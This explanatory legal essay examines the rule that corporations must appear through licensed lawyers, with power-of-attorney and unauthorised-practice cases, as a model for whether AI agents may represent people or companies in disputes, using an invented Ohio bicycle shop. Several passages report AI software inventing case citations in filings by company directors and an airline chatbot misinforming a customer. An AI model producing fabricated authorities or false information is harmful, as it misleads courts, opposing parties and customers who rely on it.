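# Lawyer-only representation of corporations as a model for which AI agents may represent people and companies in disputes

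## Who may speak for whom in a dispute

In most common-law courts a person may argue their own case without a lawyer, but under the corporate-representation rule a corporation can appear only through a licensed lawyer. Broader laws against the unauthorised practice of law (UPL) bar people without a licence from doing legal work for others. Legislatures and judges made these rules for human representatives. Software can now draft a complaint, file it and bargain with the other side, so courts, government agencies and payment companies have to decide which software, if any, may act for a person or a company in a dispute. The existing rules are a natural place to start because they already determine who may speak for somebody else.

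A party is a person or organisation that sues, is sued, or is otherwise bound by the outcome of a dispute. A principal is anyone on whose behalf another acts. A tenant who sends a lawyer to court is both a party to the case and the lawyer's principal. A tenant who goes without a lawyer represents herself, which American courts call appearing pro se or in propria persona ("in one's own person"). A licensed lawyer (an attorney in the United States) is someone the authorities have admitted to practise law and can discipline.

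Lawyers and programmers use the word "agent" differently. The usual American legal definition comes from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. It is not a statute, but judges often follow it. As Desai and Riedl (2026) explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, the definition requires one person, the principal, to show that they want another to act for them and under their control, and the other to agree. The agent's authorised acts then bind the principal, and that authority extends somewhat beyond the literal instructions. In their example, a boss tells an assistant only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant probably has authority to spend $150 on an overnight courier, even though the post would have cost $75.

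An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions, such as filing or negotiating, towards a goal someone has set. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) contrasts "copilots", language models that produce text on request, with "autopilots", which plan and carry out a task, such as negotiating a health insurance plan, with little supervision. Whether such software is also an agent in the legal sense is a separate question.

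### What a power of attorney does not permit

The ordinary way to let someone act for you is to sign a power of attorney, which appoints that person as your attorney-in-fact. Despite the name, an attorney-in-fact need not be a lawyer. *Power of Attorney*, a self-help page from the Orange County Superior Court, lists everyday examples such as signing the contract for a house, selling a car and paying bills.

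A power of attorney can cover much of a lawsuit. Under Section 1337.53 of the Ohio Revised Code, an attorney-in-fact with general authority over claims and litigation may assert a claim before a court, accept service of court papers, agree to a compromise and pay a judgment. The list also includes "appear for the principal", which a reader could fairly take to mean that the attorney-in-fact may argue in court.

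Terry Drake, a Californian without a law licence, drew that conclusion from a very similar statute. Two women had each signed a form, written by the legislature, authorising him to act for her in litigation. For Tina Posey, he asked a family court to order Paul Posey to stay 100 yards from her home, but the court commissioner told him that only she or her lawyer could appear. For Susanne Forster, he filed a brief on where her son should live, but the judge struck it out and would not let him speak at the hearing. Drake then went to the appeal court and argued that he could appear in each woman's place, because she had a right to appear for herself and had authorised him to act for her.

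In *Drake v. Superior Court* (1994), the California Court of Appeal rejected the argument that the state's statutory power of attorney form lets its holder, the attorney-in-fact, represent the signer in court. Self-representation means acting for oneself, so nobody can appear "in their own person" for somebody else. The form also did not override other statutes. It covered only lawful acts, and practising law without a licence is a misdemeanour in California. The judges also relied on a close reading of the statute by the state's Attorney General. The statute allowed an attorney-in-fact to verify pleadings (swear that a party's written claims are true) and to contract and pay for the preparation of briefs. A legislature that wanted attorneys-in-fact to write the briefs themselves would hardly have spelled out the smaller power of paying for them.

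On this reading, the attorney-in-fact stands in for the client, deciding whether to sue, whom to hire and when to settle, but only a lawyer can do the lawyer's work. Drake could still have delivered and filed papers at the clerk's office, which the judges considered clerical work. He also argued that free speech gives litigants a right to address a court through a non-lawyer of their choice. The judges did not decide this, because only the two women could raise that argument and neither was a party to his petition.

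R. Lin Coleman, who ran an Ohio business called Trouble R Us Consumer Advocates, filed complaints in court for a customer who had signed a limited power of attorney. In *Disciplinary Counsel v. Coleman* (2000), the Supreme Court of Ohio rejected the theory that a power of attorney lets a non-lawyer do this. The court had met the theory so often that it set out to expose the "sophistry". One of its reasons, the age of the distinction between attorneys-in-fact, who act under a power of attorney, and attorneys at law, is a weak reason for keeping that distinction. It dates back to at least 1402, when English justices examined attorneys and entered their names on a roll.

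The better reason is that clients are not entitled to relax the rule. Ohio's constitution puts the practice of law under the supreme court, which sets standards for admission, conduct and continuing education to protect the public's interest in competent representation. If any client could waive those standards by contract, the court's control would be meaningless. The legislature has also provided, in Section 4705.01 of the Ohio Revised Code, that nobody may "commence, conduct, or defend" a case to which they are not a party unless the court has admitted them to the bar. The judges held that a private contract cannot override a prohibition based on public policy.

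A representative therefore needs permission from both the principal and the forum, meaning the court, agency, arbitrator or company that handles the dispute. The principal decides whether someone may act for them and on what terms, and the forum decides whom it will hear. An authorised representative is someone with both permissions. Coleman and Drake had only their principals' consent.

Settlement is less simple than the Ohio list of powers suggests. Stephen Telford, who was not a lawyer, ran a one-man business called Kennedy, Katz & Rose. He searched a county court index for new debt and foreclosure suits, wrote to the defendants offering to settle their cases, had them sign powers of attorney, and then negotiated with the opposing lawyers. His letters stated that the business employed no attorneys. He told one customer that delay risked triple damages of $17,706.37, but the complaint asked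 for $5,900.79, which was already tripled. In *Cincinnati Bar Assn. v. Telford* (1999), the Supreme Court of Ohio found that he had practised law without a licence, and that neither the disclaimer nor the powers of attorney protected him. An attorney-in-fact may accept a settlement on the principal's behalf, but someone who makes a business of advising defendants on their exposure and negotiating pending suits is doing a lawyer's work. The boundary is not sharp, and an AI agent that negotiates could easily fall on either side of it.

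People have kept trying to use powers of attorney to represent companies and individuals in court. The Supreme Court of Ohio (2005) found that Para-Legals, Inc. had tried to represent a Florida corporation in a municipal court through the "sham authority" of a power of attorney. In a case before the Supreme Court of Ohio (2009), a man had repeatedly filed court papers for one woman, some of them in a debt-collection suit, and the board that hears complaints about the unauthorized practice of law recommended $20,000 in civil penalties.

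### The legal status of software

All of these representatives could at least hold a power of attorney. Software is in a weaker position, for a reason Powell traces through the Restatement in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. Principal and agent must each be a person, meaning an individual, a government body, or an organisation or other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. A corporation qualifies, but a computer program, according to the drafters' commentary, "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", in the same class as animals and inanimate objects, so when a program places an order or sends an offer, the law attributes the act to the person using it.

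The Restatement describes programs as instrumentalities "at present", which leaves room for a different answer later. Powell argued in 2020 that its drafters had in mind simple programs that follow fixed instructions, and that the law should recognise systems that cope with unforeseen situations as persons for the purposes of agency. The factual part of this argument has held up, since AI agents now do far more than the programs of 2006. But the Restatement's test is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, and greater ability does not give a program a licence it could lose or property from which to pay a judgment.

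A federal appeals court took a similar view of a current AI agent in August 2026. Amazon had sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking statute, over an assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser that shops on Amazon for users. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" and held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. They held this even though the assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers and received instructions back on how to navigate the site.

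The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that it came on appeal from a preliminary injunction, at the start of the litigation, and depended on the meaning of "access" in one federal statute and its California counterpart. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, and whether a developer with more control over its software might count as the one gaining access. So the user answers for the AI agent in the ordinary case, but the decision does not establish a general rule that the developer never does.

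Scholars disagree more about vocabulary than about this result. Desai and Riedl argue that an AI agent is a tool, because agency requires two parties who consent and software cannot consent to anything. They add that agency law disciplines human agents through the threat of lawsuits and lost pay, which does not deter software. Kolt still finds agency law useful for spotting problems, such as an AI agent that has more information than its user or serves someone else's interests. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, use the term "non-personal agents", but they too attribute these agents' conduct to identifiable human principals.

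An AI agent therefore cannot even be an attorney-in-fact, as Drake and Coleman were. An attorney-in-fact is a kind of agent, and under the Restatement a program cannot be an agent, whatever document its user signs. The company that supplies the software is a person and could accept the appointment, but it would then face the same ban on unlicensed practice as Telford. Powell also discusses a workaround from the law professor Shawn Bayern, who proposed forming a limited liability company, leaving it with no members and putting software in control. Such a company would be a person, but it would also be an artificial entity and so would need a lawyer in court.

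If an AI agent is treated as a tool, then, for example, a tenant who uses one to prepare her own case is arguably still representing herself. A company cannot make that argument as easily, because an artificial entity cannot appear "in person", as the California Court of Appeal held in *Paradise v. Nowlin* (1948).

### Representing a principal and answering for an AI agent

The main question is which AI agents may represent a principal, that is, file, negotiate or argue for a person or company in a dispute. This is easy to confuse with the question of who may represent an AI agent when its own conduct is in dispute.

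Amazon's suit was about an AI agent's shopping, but the parties were two companies and nobody had to speak for the agent. Nobody had to speak for Air Canada's chatbot either, after it wrongly told a customer that a discount was available. The customer brought the claim against the airline, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's defence that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives". *Agentic AI Part II*, a commentary by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, states that AI agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. Some person or organisation therefore has to answer in their place.

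The same AI agent can raise the question of whether it may represent someone and the question of who is responsible for its conduct. An agent that negotiates a refund is representing its principal. If it accepts a figure that the principal never approved, its conduct becomes the subject of the next dispute. A court could allow AI agents to file small claims without having decided who pays when one of them files a false claim.

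### The facts of Harbor Cycles

Harbor Cycles LLC is an invented company that sells and repairs bicycles in Ohio. Its only owner, Ruth Keller, runs the shop and is not a lawyer. The company subscribes to an AI agent from a software firm. Keller has given the agent access to the company's email and accounts and told it to recover money owed to the business. No lawyer reviews the agent's work.

In March, a trade-fair organiser charges the company's card $300 for a stand that Keller had cancelled. The AI agent disputes the charge with the card issuer, attaches the cancellation email and answers the issuer's questions.

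In May a supplier, also a company, takes $4,800 for wheels and never delivers them. The AI agent writes to demand the money back and gets no reply. It then prepares a claim, the evidence and an argument for the hearing in the small claims division of the local municipal court, which uses a simplified procedure for low-value cases.

The court finds for the supplier. Keller tells the AI agent to appeal, and it drafts a notice of appeal and a brief in the name of Harbor Cycles LLC.

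## Why a corporation must appear through a lawyer

Even if Ruth Keller had written the Harbor Cycles appeal without software, most American courts would have refused to let her argue it, because the company is the party and she is not a lawyer.

A corporation can sue and defend suits in its own name. In a court of record, which applies formal rules of procedure and evidence, the corporate-representation rule requires it to appear through a licensed lawyer. A director, officer or employee without a law licence cannot represent it there. Outside court, the company may sign leases, hire staff and pay bills through anyone it authorises.

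### From Osborn to Rowland

English courts worked in much the same way. According to the South Carolina Court of Appeals' 1837 decision in *Meriwether v. Bank of Hamburg*, a corporation in England answered a suit through an attorney it appointed under its seal. If no attorney appeared, the plaintiff had to force the company into court with a distringas, a writ for seizing the defendant's goods.

American courts usually trace the rule to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Osborn v. U.S. Bank* (1824). Ohio had taxed the Bank of the United States, and the bank sued after a collector working for Ralph Osborn, the state auditor, took about $98,000 from its office in Chillicothe. Osborn's side objected, among other things, that the court record did not contain the document authorising the bank's lawyer to act. Nobody disputed that a corporation "can only appear by attorney". On this point the justices decided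 only whether the lawyer had to prove his authority, and held that he did not. The government had licensed him and the court had admitted him to its bar, so his appearance was evidence that the client had authorised him. In practice, a licence covered both permissions a representative needs, the forum's and the principal's.

The rule came up again in 1840, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Commercial & Railroad Bank v. Slocomb, Richards & Co*. Citizens of Louisiana had sued a bank in Vicksburg, Mississippi, and the bank objected to the federal court's jurisdiction because of where two of its stockholders lived. In a passage reproduced on the case-law site Go Syfert, the justices concluded that the bank had not given up this objection by appearing through a lawyer. They reasoned that a corporation cannot lose a right by appearing in the only way the law allows.

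In federal courts the rule now rests on a statute that does not mention corporations. FindLaw's *28 U.S.C. § 1654* (2024) gives the text as "the parties may plead and conduct their own cases personally or by counsel". Courts have consistently read this to require companies to use counsel, although a company is a party and could claim the same choice on a literal reading. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explains that an artificial entity cannot plead or conduct its own case, which leaves only "by counsel".

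The modern authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). A council of prison inmates wanted to sue without paying court fees, under a statute that excuses a "person" too poor to pay. The Court held that only a human being qualifies. One reason was that the statute's wording implies the applicant may end up arguing the case alone, which an artificial entity may not do. Another was that an entity cannot swear the required statement of poverty or be imprisoned for lying in it.

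The Supreme Court didn't have to justify the rule in *Osborn* or *Rowland*, because both sides conceded it in *Osborn* and the justices used it in *Rowland* to help interpret a different statute. Most of the reasoning for the rule comes from lower federal courts and from the states.

### Partnerships, LLCs and sole owners

Federal courts apply the rule to other organizations as well as corporations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *United States v. Brown* (2002) quotes an appeals court's view that only a licensed lawyer may represent a corporation or partnership, no matter how closely a layperson is associated with it. The judge in *Robinson v. Jewell* applied the same reasoning to an Indian tribe. For company owners, the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona has a help page titled *Can I represent my own corporation?*, which answers "No".

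The best-known case on sole owners is *United States v. High Country Broad. Co., Inc* (1993), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. C.R. Crisler was the president and only shareholder of High Country Broadcasting. A lawyer had filed the company's answer to a government suit but had agreed to do nothing more, and Crisler then tried to represent the company himself. The trial judge ordered the company to hire a lawyer for the rest of the case. It did not, and the judge entered a default judgment, meaning the company lost without a trial.

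Crisler had also asked to join the case as a party himself. The federal rules allow this when someone's interests are at stake and the existing parties represent them inadequately. High Country was certainly representing Crisler's interests inadequately, because without a lawyer it could not speak in court. The appeal judges still refused. They reasoned that Crisler was to blame for the missing lawyer, and that letting a sole shareholder join this way would be "an end run" around Section 1654. Crisler's connection with High Country did not change, but a footnote records that he had since qualified as a lawyer and was now acting for both himself and the company.

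Other owners have tried to turn the company's claim into their own. In a 2012 Tenth Circuit case, a man named Naekel said that his company had transferred all its rights in the lawsuit to him. The judges said that courts have rejected this tactic, and they treated him as the only appellant. Shin-Lin Liu sued a bank over money that had left an account belonging to his limited liability company (LLC). In *Shin-Lin Liu v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that he could not sue for himself, because the claim was not his, and could not appeal for the company, because he was not a lawyer.

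The rule can block even an appeal that challenges it. Robert Pace, a non-lawyer, asked a bankruptcy judge for permission to appear for a debtor company, and the judge refused. Pace appealed, but the district court dismissed the appeal on the ground that he could not represent the company there either. The First Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In Re Victor Publishers, Inc* (1976).

Harbor Cycles is an LLC, much like the company in *Dutch Village Mall v. Pelletti*, which the Washington Court of Appeals decided in 2011. Jay Lei, who said he was the sole owner of a company with a shopping mall, sued a tenant for unpaid rent and signed the papers himself. He argued that he was much like a sole proprietor, someone who runs a business without forming a company, because he made all the decisions and took all the risks. The court answered that an LLC is a separate legal entity even when it has only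 one owner. A sole proprietor has no such entity, so if Keller had never formed the LLC, she would have been the party herself and could have argued her own appeal.

### The reasons, tested on a company with one owner

Courts give several reasons for the rule, and most of them fit awkwardly when one person owns and runs the company. (Whether they fit software is a separate question.)

The most common reason is that a corporation has no body and cannot appear in person. The Supreme Court of California considered this reason in *Merco Constr. Engineers, Inc. v. Municipal Court* (1978), after the state legislature had passed a statute letting a corporation appear in a municipal court through a director, officer or employee. Merco, a building company, argued that the statute made the corporation a person for this purpose, so a company whose officer appeared was representing itself. Most of the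 judges rejected this as a fiction. They reasoned that a corporation always acts through somebody else, so the statute only changed who could appear for it. Treating the officers as the company's "self" would also contradict the settled principle that a company is distinct from the people who run it.

This argument is sound, but it shows only that somebody must speak for the company, and neither a lawyer nor a director is the company itself. To require a lawyer, courts add that speaking for another in court is the practice of law. When a company has a single owner, the idea that the owner speaks for "another" is rather formal. Washington judges said in 1986 that a sole stockholder who appeared for his company was in fact acting for himself. Lei relied on that decision, but the Washington Court of Appeals declined to follow it, partly because the stockholder in the 1986 case had asked for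 permission to appear, so his company could not complain on appeal about getting it.

Courts also worry that a lay representative owes the court no professional duty and that no bar authority can discipline one. The judges in *Merco* imagined a disbarred lawyer who becomes a bill collector and moves from company to company, pressing weak claims against low-income people who tend not to defend themselves. That danger is real but has little to do with Keller, who would appear only for her own company. She would owe the court no professional duty, but the same would be true if the supplier had sued her personally, and the court would then have to hear her.

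Much the same objection applies to the argument about competent filings, because individuals who represent themselves also file poor papers. The Washington judges, quoting a federal court, said that lay litigants bring "pleadings that are awkwardly drafted, motions that are inarticulately presented". Lei, for example, had added allegations of bad faith and "revenue fraud" to a simple rent claim. He had also asked to win by default when the tenant's lawyer had already appeared, and he would not withdraw the request even after the tenant filed an answer. Justice Tobriner, dissenting in *Merco*, pointed out that individuals have long argued their own cases without leaving the legal system "in shambles", and saw no reason why companies would do more harm.

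One reply to Tobriner is that courts tolerate the trouble self-represented people cause because a person has a right to be heard in person, and a company has no such right. The reply is fair, but it depends on the first argument, that the company is not its owner.

A bad advocate can also lose other people's money. A company with one owner has no other shareholders to protect, but it may have staff and creditors. A judge made this point in *Goldwind Australia Pty Ltd v Ozlift Kranes Pty Ltd* (Federal Court of Australia, 2026), which concerned a crane company with a single shareholder and 13 employees. An individual who argues her own case badly puts her creditors at a similar risk, so this reason too separates companies from individuals only by degree. The Washington judges had the more practical concern that, if sole owners were exempt, courts would first have to find out who qualified.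 When the trial judge asked Lei in what capacity he was there, he answered "As an owner-partner". Ownership can also change during a case.

The last reason is that owners who choose the corporate form must accept its burdens along with its benefits. People form an LLC to limit their liability. The judges observed that if the tenant had been suing Dutch Village Mall, Lei would hardly have agreed that he and the company were the same, since that would have made him personally liable. This is the only one of the reasons that applies fully to a sole owner. But it concerns fairness between the parties and does not explain why limited liability should require the owner to hire a lawyer. A court worried about leaving an opponent with unpaid costs could make the owner personally liable for them.

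A lawyer can also cost more than the claim is worth. Harbor Cycles lost $4,800, and Tobriner thought the legislature was entitled to take the expense of a lawyer into account in disputes of this size.

### When a non-lawyer files anyway

In *Paradise v. Nowlin*, a company had a lawyer at trial, lost, and then filed its own notice of appeal, as Harbor Cycles has done. The company had not paid the filing fee, which was enough for the California Court of Appeal to dismiss the appeal. The court also said the notice was void because the company had no power to represent itself. Neither side had raised this point, but the court considered it more important than the unpaid fee. A void document has no legal effect, so a deadline passes as if nobody had filed anything.

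The same court, the California Court of Appeal, doubted this half a century later in *CLD Construction, Inc. v. City of San Ramon* (2004). CLD had contracted to build a public skateboard park for $227,700 and wanted $159,877.02 from the city for delays. Its owner signed the complaint himself and filed it on the last day allowed. A law firm took over about seven weeks later, before the city had responded, but the trial judge still held that the complaint was a nullity. Because the filing deadline had passed, CLD lost its claim.

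The appeal judges reversed. They reasoned that a company has the legal capacity to sue whether or not it has a lawyer, and that voiding its complaint because it lacks a lawyer's signature would make the lawyer almost a necessary party to the case. They compared the company to children who sue without a guardian. The guardian requirement protects children, so when two minors came to trial alone, the court found guardians for them and let the case continue. The lawyer requirement likewise protects the company, as well as the court. The company can therefore cure the missing signature within a reasonable time, though it may first have to pay what its opponent spent on the objection.

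By the California Court of Appeal's count, federal courts had taken this approach for 40 years, but the states were divided. Wisconsin's supreme court had dismissed a company's appeal because no lawyer had signed the notice, while Arizona's courts had given a company that made the same mistake a chance to correct it. Under the Arizona approach, Keller can hire a lawyer to sign Harbor Cycles' notice and take over the case. If the notice is void, a lawyer she hires after the deadline cannot fix it by signing.

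Courts that let a company fix the problem by hiring a lawyer do not wait indefinitely. High Country lost by default after ignoring an order to find a lawyer. The trial judge gave Lei's company 30 days to get a lawyer's signature and fined Lei $750, though the appeal judges cancelled the fine because the 1986 decision had given his argument some basis. In a forfeiture case reproduced on FindLaw, Fabross lost its appeal over a Houston property because a non-lawyer had signed both the notice of appeal and the opening brief.

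### Who may make an exception

Even California's rule has exceptions, and the Court of Appeal listed several in *CLD*. A company does not need a lawyer before an administrative agency, and a lay officer may ask a court clerk to register a judgment from another state, because the clerk has no discretion to refuse. The oldest exception on the list is for small claims, which Ohio also exempts. California barred lawyers from its small claims courts, so a company that could appear only through a lawyer could have been sued there without being able to defend itself. A court therefore held in 1946 that some suitable human being must be allowed to speak for the company.

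Merco wanted to appear without a lawyer in municipal court too, and a statute allowed it. The Supreme Court of California struck the statute down by four votes to three. The majority held that the state constitution gives the courts the power to decide who is qualified to practise law. The legislature may set minimum standards, but it cannot require judges to accept people they consider unqualified. Small claims were different because companies could not use lawyers there, whereas Merco was free to hire one. The Supreme Court of Ohio reasoned similarly when it refused to let clients waive its standards by signing a power of attorney.

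The dissents are at least as persuasive. Justice Newman found no such clear prohibition in the constitution's "vague commands" on the separation of powers. Tobriner noted that the majority cited no case in which a court had struck down such a statute. All the decisions behind the rule came from places where the legislature had not addressed the question. The majority also had no evidence of abuse, and Tobriner would have let the experiment continue until it demonstrably interfered with justice.

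*Merco* is a decision about one state's constitution. But where courts take the same view of their own powers, a legislature would need the judges' agreement to let nonlawyers represent companies in ordinary courts.

### Courts that may give permission

Some other common-law countries start from the same rule but let a judge relax it. A corporation in the Federal Court of Australia must proceed through a lawyer, but another rule lets the judge waive any requirement. England's Civil Procedure Rules allow an employee to represent a company at trial if the company authorises it and the court permits it. New Zealand's High Court and the courts of Singapore also hear requests from directors to represent their companies.

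Australian judges have built up a list of things to consider. The versions in *Goldwind* and in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian LinkedIn Pty Ltd v Registrar of Trade Marks* (2026) come to this:

- whether the company, or the people behind it, can afford a lawyer
- how complicated the case is, and whether the proposed representative has the skill and the command of English to conduct it
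- whether that person can be as objective as an independent lawyer
- whether they will also be a witness
- whether it matters that nobody can discipline them
- how the case has gone so far, and whether a lawyer would make it quicker or cheaper
- whether the company is a defendant, which counts in its favour

These are largely the American reasons for the rule, except that the judge asks how far each one applies to the company in question.

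In *Goldwind*, wind-farm contractors had sued the crane company and its owner, Beau Hammerstein, over hostile social media posts. The crane company counterclaimed for damages over a cancelled contract. Hammerstein had put $1.25 million of retirement money and savings into the business and borrowed against the family home. Lawyers had clearly helped with the court papers, and the contractors objected that a company that could pay for this help could pay for a lawyer to act throughout the case. The judge saw a paradox in this objection, because the lawyers' help was why the case had gone reasonably well.

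He let Hammerstein represent the company on two conditions: a lawyer must help prepare every document it files, and a lawyer must appear at any contested hearing. Hammerstein could handle the routine business of the case. This arrangement removed most of the usual objections. Hammerstein would be the company's main witness but would not also be its advocate at contested hearings, and the Federal Court of Australia could withdraw the permission if the arrangement worked badly.

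A few weeks later the same court, the Federal Court of Australia, refused to let Tawfek Mahmoud represent his company. Mahmoud, an engineer with a doctorate, was one of three owners of the company, which wanted to register "The Australian LinkedIn" and similar names as a trade mark. The appeal papers ran to 50 pages and included discrimination claims under four statutes, one of which does not seem to exist. Mahmoud argued that the case was exceptionally complex and that nobody else knew its 9,000 pages of evidence so well. The judge thought that much of the complexity came from not having a lawyer, and that someone so deeply involved would struggle to be objective about what to leave out. The company had no money, but it had offered no evidence about its owners' finances. The court accepted that the refusal might end the case, and added that it might have ruled differently on a plain trade-mark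 appeal.

### Company representatives who relied on AI

In several recent cases the person who wanted to speak for a company had also used AI to write the court papers.

A New York statute requires a corporation to appear by attorney, and judges have no discretion to waive the requirement. In *Augustin v Formula 3 Brooklyn Inc* (2025), in the New York Supreme Court, Kings County, workers sued a car-wash company and two men, Barry and Boris Itzkowitz, over unpaid wages. Barry Itzkowitz had been appearing for himself and, in breach of the statute, for the company. The two men also filed a long AI-generated motion asking the judge to punish the workers and their lawyers. The judge checked one memorandum and found at least five errors. The citation for a supposed civil case, *Graziano v. County of Nassau*, led to a burglary appeal, and *Graziano* does not appear to exist.

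The judge ordered the men to follow the court's AI rule, which requires litigants to name the program, identify the passages it wrote and certify that they have checked them. They missed the deadline, so he called a hearing on financial penalties. The rule that a corporation must appear through a lawyer could keep Itzkowitz from speaking for the company, but it was of limited use because each man had a right to defend himself. The court and the workers' lawyers still had to read the AI-written papers.

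David Mikhael had a better claim to speak for his company than most directors. He was the sole director and shareholder of Deuteronomy 28 Investments, which held property in trust for his family and had acknowledged a debt of at least $2.1 million. He had a law degree, and the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory had admitted him as a lawyer in 2011. But he no longer had a practising certificate, the renewable licence a lawyer needs to act for clients. He had let it lapse in 2012 because his employer did not require one.

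In *Geha Enterprises Pty Ltd v Deuteronomy 28 Investments Pty Ltd* (2026), Mikhael's written argument to the ACT Supreme Court cited three cases. One was irrelevant, and AI software had invented the other two. The judge wrote that he had at first been inclined to let the company appear without a lawyer but had changed his mind. The loan documents raised questions of some complexity, and Mikhael had offered no evidence that the company could not afford a lawyer.

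The false citations weakened Mikhael's case by making it hard to believe that his training put him above any other layperson. They also showed why a law degree was no substitute for a practising certificate, which a regulator can take away. A lawyer who held a certificate might have faced disciplinary proceedings for the same conduct, but Mikhael did not.

The press report *High Court prevents director who used AI to draft filing* describes a similar case in New Zealand. A director asked to represent his company, RAP Holdings, which was suing the insurer Vero over earthquake damage to a house in Christchurch. His request cited a case that AI seems to have invented, and he admitted using AI and apologised. The judge refused permission in *RAP Holdings v Vero* (2026), partly because the director's reliance on AI raised doubts that he could handle the legal issues. The judge also doubted his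 objectivity, because the house was his home and he insisted that the dispute was mainly about facts when the main issues were legal.

Kumarandy Alaguraj was the sole director and shareholder of Dot Safety Solutions, whose former landlord wanted the Singapore High Court to stop them both from filing any more applications about an old rent dispute. In *Landscape Engineering Pte Ltd v Dot Safety Solutions Pte Ltd and another* (2025), the judge let him represent the company even though he needed an interpreter and had repeatedly broken basic procedural rules. His AI-written submissions had also cited at least six fictitious cases, and the judge called the false citations "a very serious matter".

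The wording of Singapore's rule helped the sole director. A company may ask the court to let one of its officers represent it if it has authorised the officer and the officer either has "sufficient executive or administrative capacity" or is a proper person to represent it. The landlord's lawyers took "capacity" to mean ability, but the judge took it to mean the officer's position in the company, which a sole director plainly has. Competence still mattered, but only as a possible reason to refuse an officer who had already met the conditions.

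The judge noted in favour of permission that the landlord had brought the company to court and that Alaguraj was also a respondent. He would be in court arguing much the same points anyway, so letting him speak for the company would add little time or expense, and the court could order him to pay costs personally. The judge gave permission for this application only, and warned him that he might have to pay if he cited fictitious cases again.

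Hammerstein, who also got permission, was a party in his own right, while Mikhael and Mahmoud were not. In these decisions, being a party seems to have mattered more than whether the director had used AI. A court that must listen to the owner anyway loses little by letting the owner speak for the company. However, Singapore's judges can give this permission only to an officer, which the rule defines as a director, a company secretary or a person employed in an executive capacity.

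## What only a lawyer may do at a hearing

An Australian director needs a judge's permission to speak for a company. In Ohio's small claims courts, a statute lets Ruth Keller speak for Harbor Cycles without asking the judge. She may tell the court what happened, but she may not engage in advocacy, which means arguing, cross-examining and similar persuasion on a party's behalf.

### Presenting a claim and arguing it

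Section 1925.17 of the Ohio Revised Code allows a company to "file and present its claim or defense" in small claims court through "any bona fide officer or salaried employee". Without a lawyer, the company may not "engage in cross-examination, argument, or other acts of advocacy". The claim must arise from a contract the company itself made or have belonged to the company from the start, so a business that buys other people's debts apparently cannot use the exception.

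The Supreme Court of Ohio applied the statute in *Cleveland Bar Assn. v. Pearlman* (2005). Alan Pearlman, who was not a lawyer, owned 99 percent of two limited liability companies that held apartment buildings, and his wife owned the rest. He filed at least 13 small claims for the companies against tenants and former tenants. The court clerk supplied the forms and notarised his signature. The magistrates let him testify but not cross-examine anyone. The local bar association complained that he was practising law for the companies. The state's board on unauthorised practice agreed and recommended an order to stop him.

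The judges dismissed the case by six votes to one. Justice Lanzinger wrote for the majority that Pearlman had only filled in printed forms with names, addresses, a statement of the claim and an amount. Small claims courts exist so that people can settle simple disputes without lawyers. The limit on claims was then $3,000, there was no jury, the ordinary rules of evidence did not apply, and the hearing had to take place within 15 to 40 days of filing. The bar association argued that Pearlman had chosen to form companies and should accept the cost of a lawyer. Lanzinger found that argument "interesting, but unpersuasive" for small claims, though judges in other states have relied on it.

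Lanzinger also called these proceedings "nonadversarial", which is hard to accept when a landlord is suing a tenant for rent. The restriction on advocacy makes them somewhat lopsided because it applies only to companies. A tenant without a lawyer may argue and cross-examine the corporate landlord's officer, who may not do the same.

Justice O'Donnell, dissenting, thought that even in a small claims court the test was whether Pearlman was acting for himself or for somebody else, and that because Pearlman had formed companies, he was acting for them. O'Donnell also thought the legislature had no power to decide who may represent others in court. The California judges in *Merco* had struck down a statute for much the same reason. Lanzinger avoided a conflict between the court and the legislature by treating Section 1925.17 as a "mere clarification" of what the court itself would allow.

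Precedent supported O'Donnell. Ohio's usual definition of practising law includes preparing court papers for someone else, and in 2002 the same court had held that a landlord's agent broke the law by filing eviction complaints. The majority replied that a court with the power to forbid lay representation can also permit it where it does not harm the public. This seems right, because the ban exists to protect the public and Pearlman had harmed nobody. It also means that the exception depends on what judges consider safe, and they could extend it to AI agents or refuse to on the same basis.

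### A more detailed list from workers' compensation

Lanzinger took this reasoning from *Cleveland Bar Assn. v. CompManagement, Inc.* (2004), in which the same court considered hearings on workplace injury claims. CompManagement was an actuarial firm whose staff, though not lawyers, represented employers before the Industrial Commission, the state agency that hears these claims. When the board on unauthorised practice recommended a ban, the commission postponed about 70 percent of its hearings within days. The state estimated that non-lawyers represented at least one side in about 95 percent of hearings.

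Justice Resnick's opinion let them continue if they kept to a list drawn up by the commission. The list is much more specific than the small claims statute. Lay representatives may investigate the facts, fill in and file the official forms, ask for a postponement, report the results of an investigation and point out documents missing from the file. They may not question a witness "directly or indirectly", cite or interpret the law, comment on the weight of the evidence, file a brief or give legal advice. So a representative can tell the hearing officer that a medical report is missing, but not that the report in the file is unconvincing. The Industrial Commission of Ohio kept the bans on questioning witnesses and citing law in a later resolution.

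In a follow-up decision, Justice O'Connor (2006) allowed an employer to give its representative a list of concerns to present to the hearing officer. The employer must have written the whole list, and it must state factual concerns and be "not drafted to persuade or to advocate". The decision is about people, but it's a useful guide to what a company officer may read out from an AI agent's notes.

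### Harbor Cycles at the hearing and on appeal

Harbor Cycles' $4,800 claim is within the current $6,000 limit, and the company made the contract itself. The table applies the Ohio rules to each step. The answers about AI are inferences from rules written for people.

| Step | May Keller do it? | May the AI agent do it alone? | May Keller use the agent's words? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in and file the claim form | Yes | No | Yes, if she checks and signs it |
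| Ask for a postponement or a judgment | Probably | No | Probably |
| Describe what happened and hand in documents | Yes | No | Yes, for facts she knows to be true |
| Cross-examine the supplier's witness | No | No | No |
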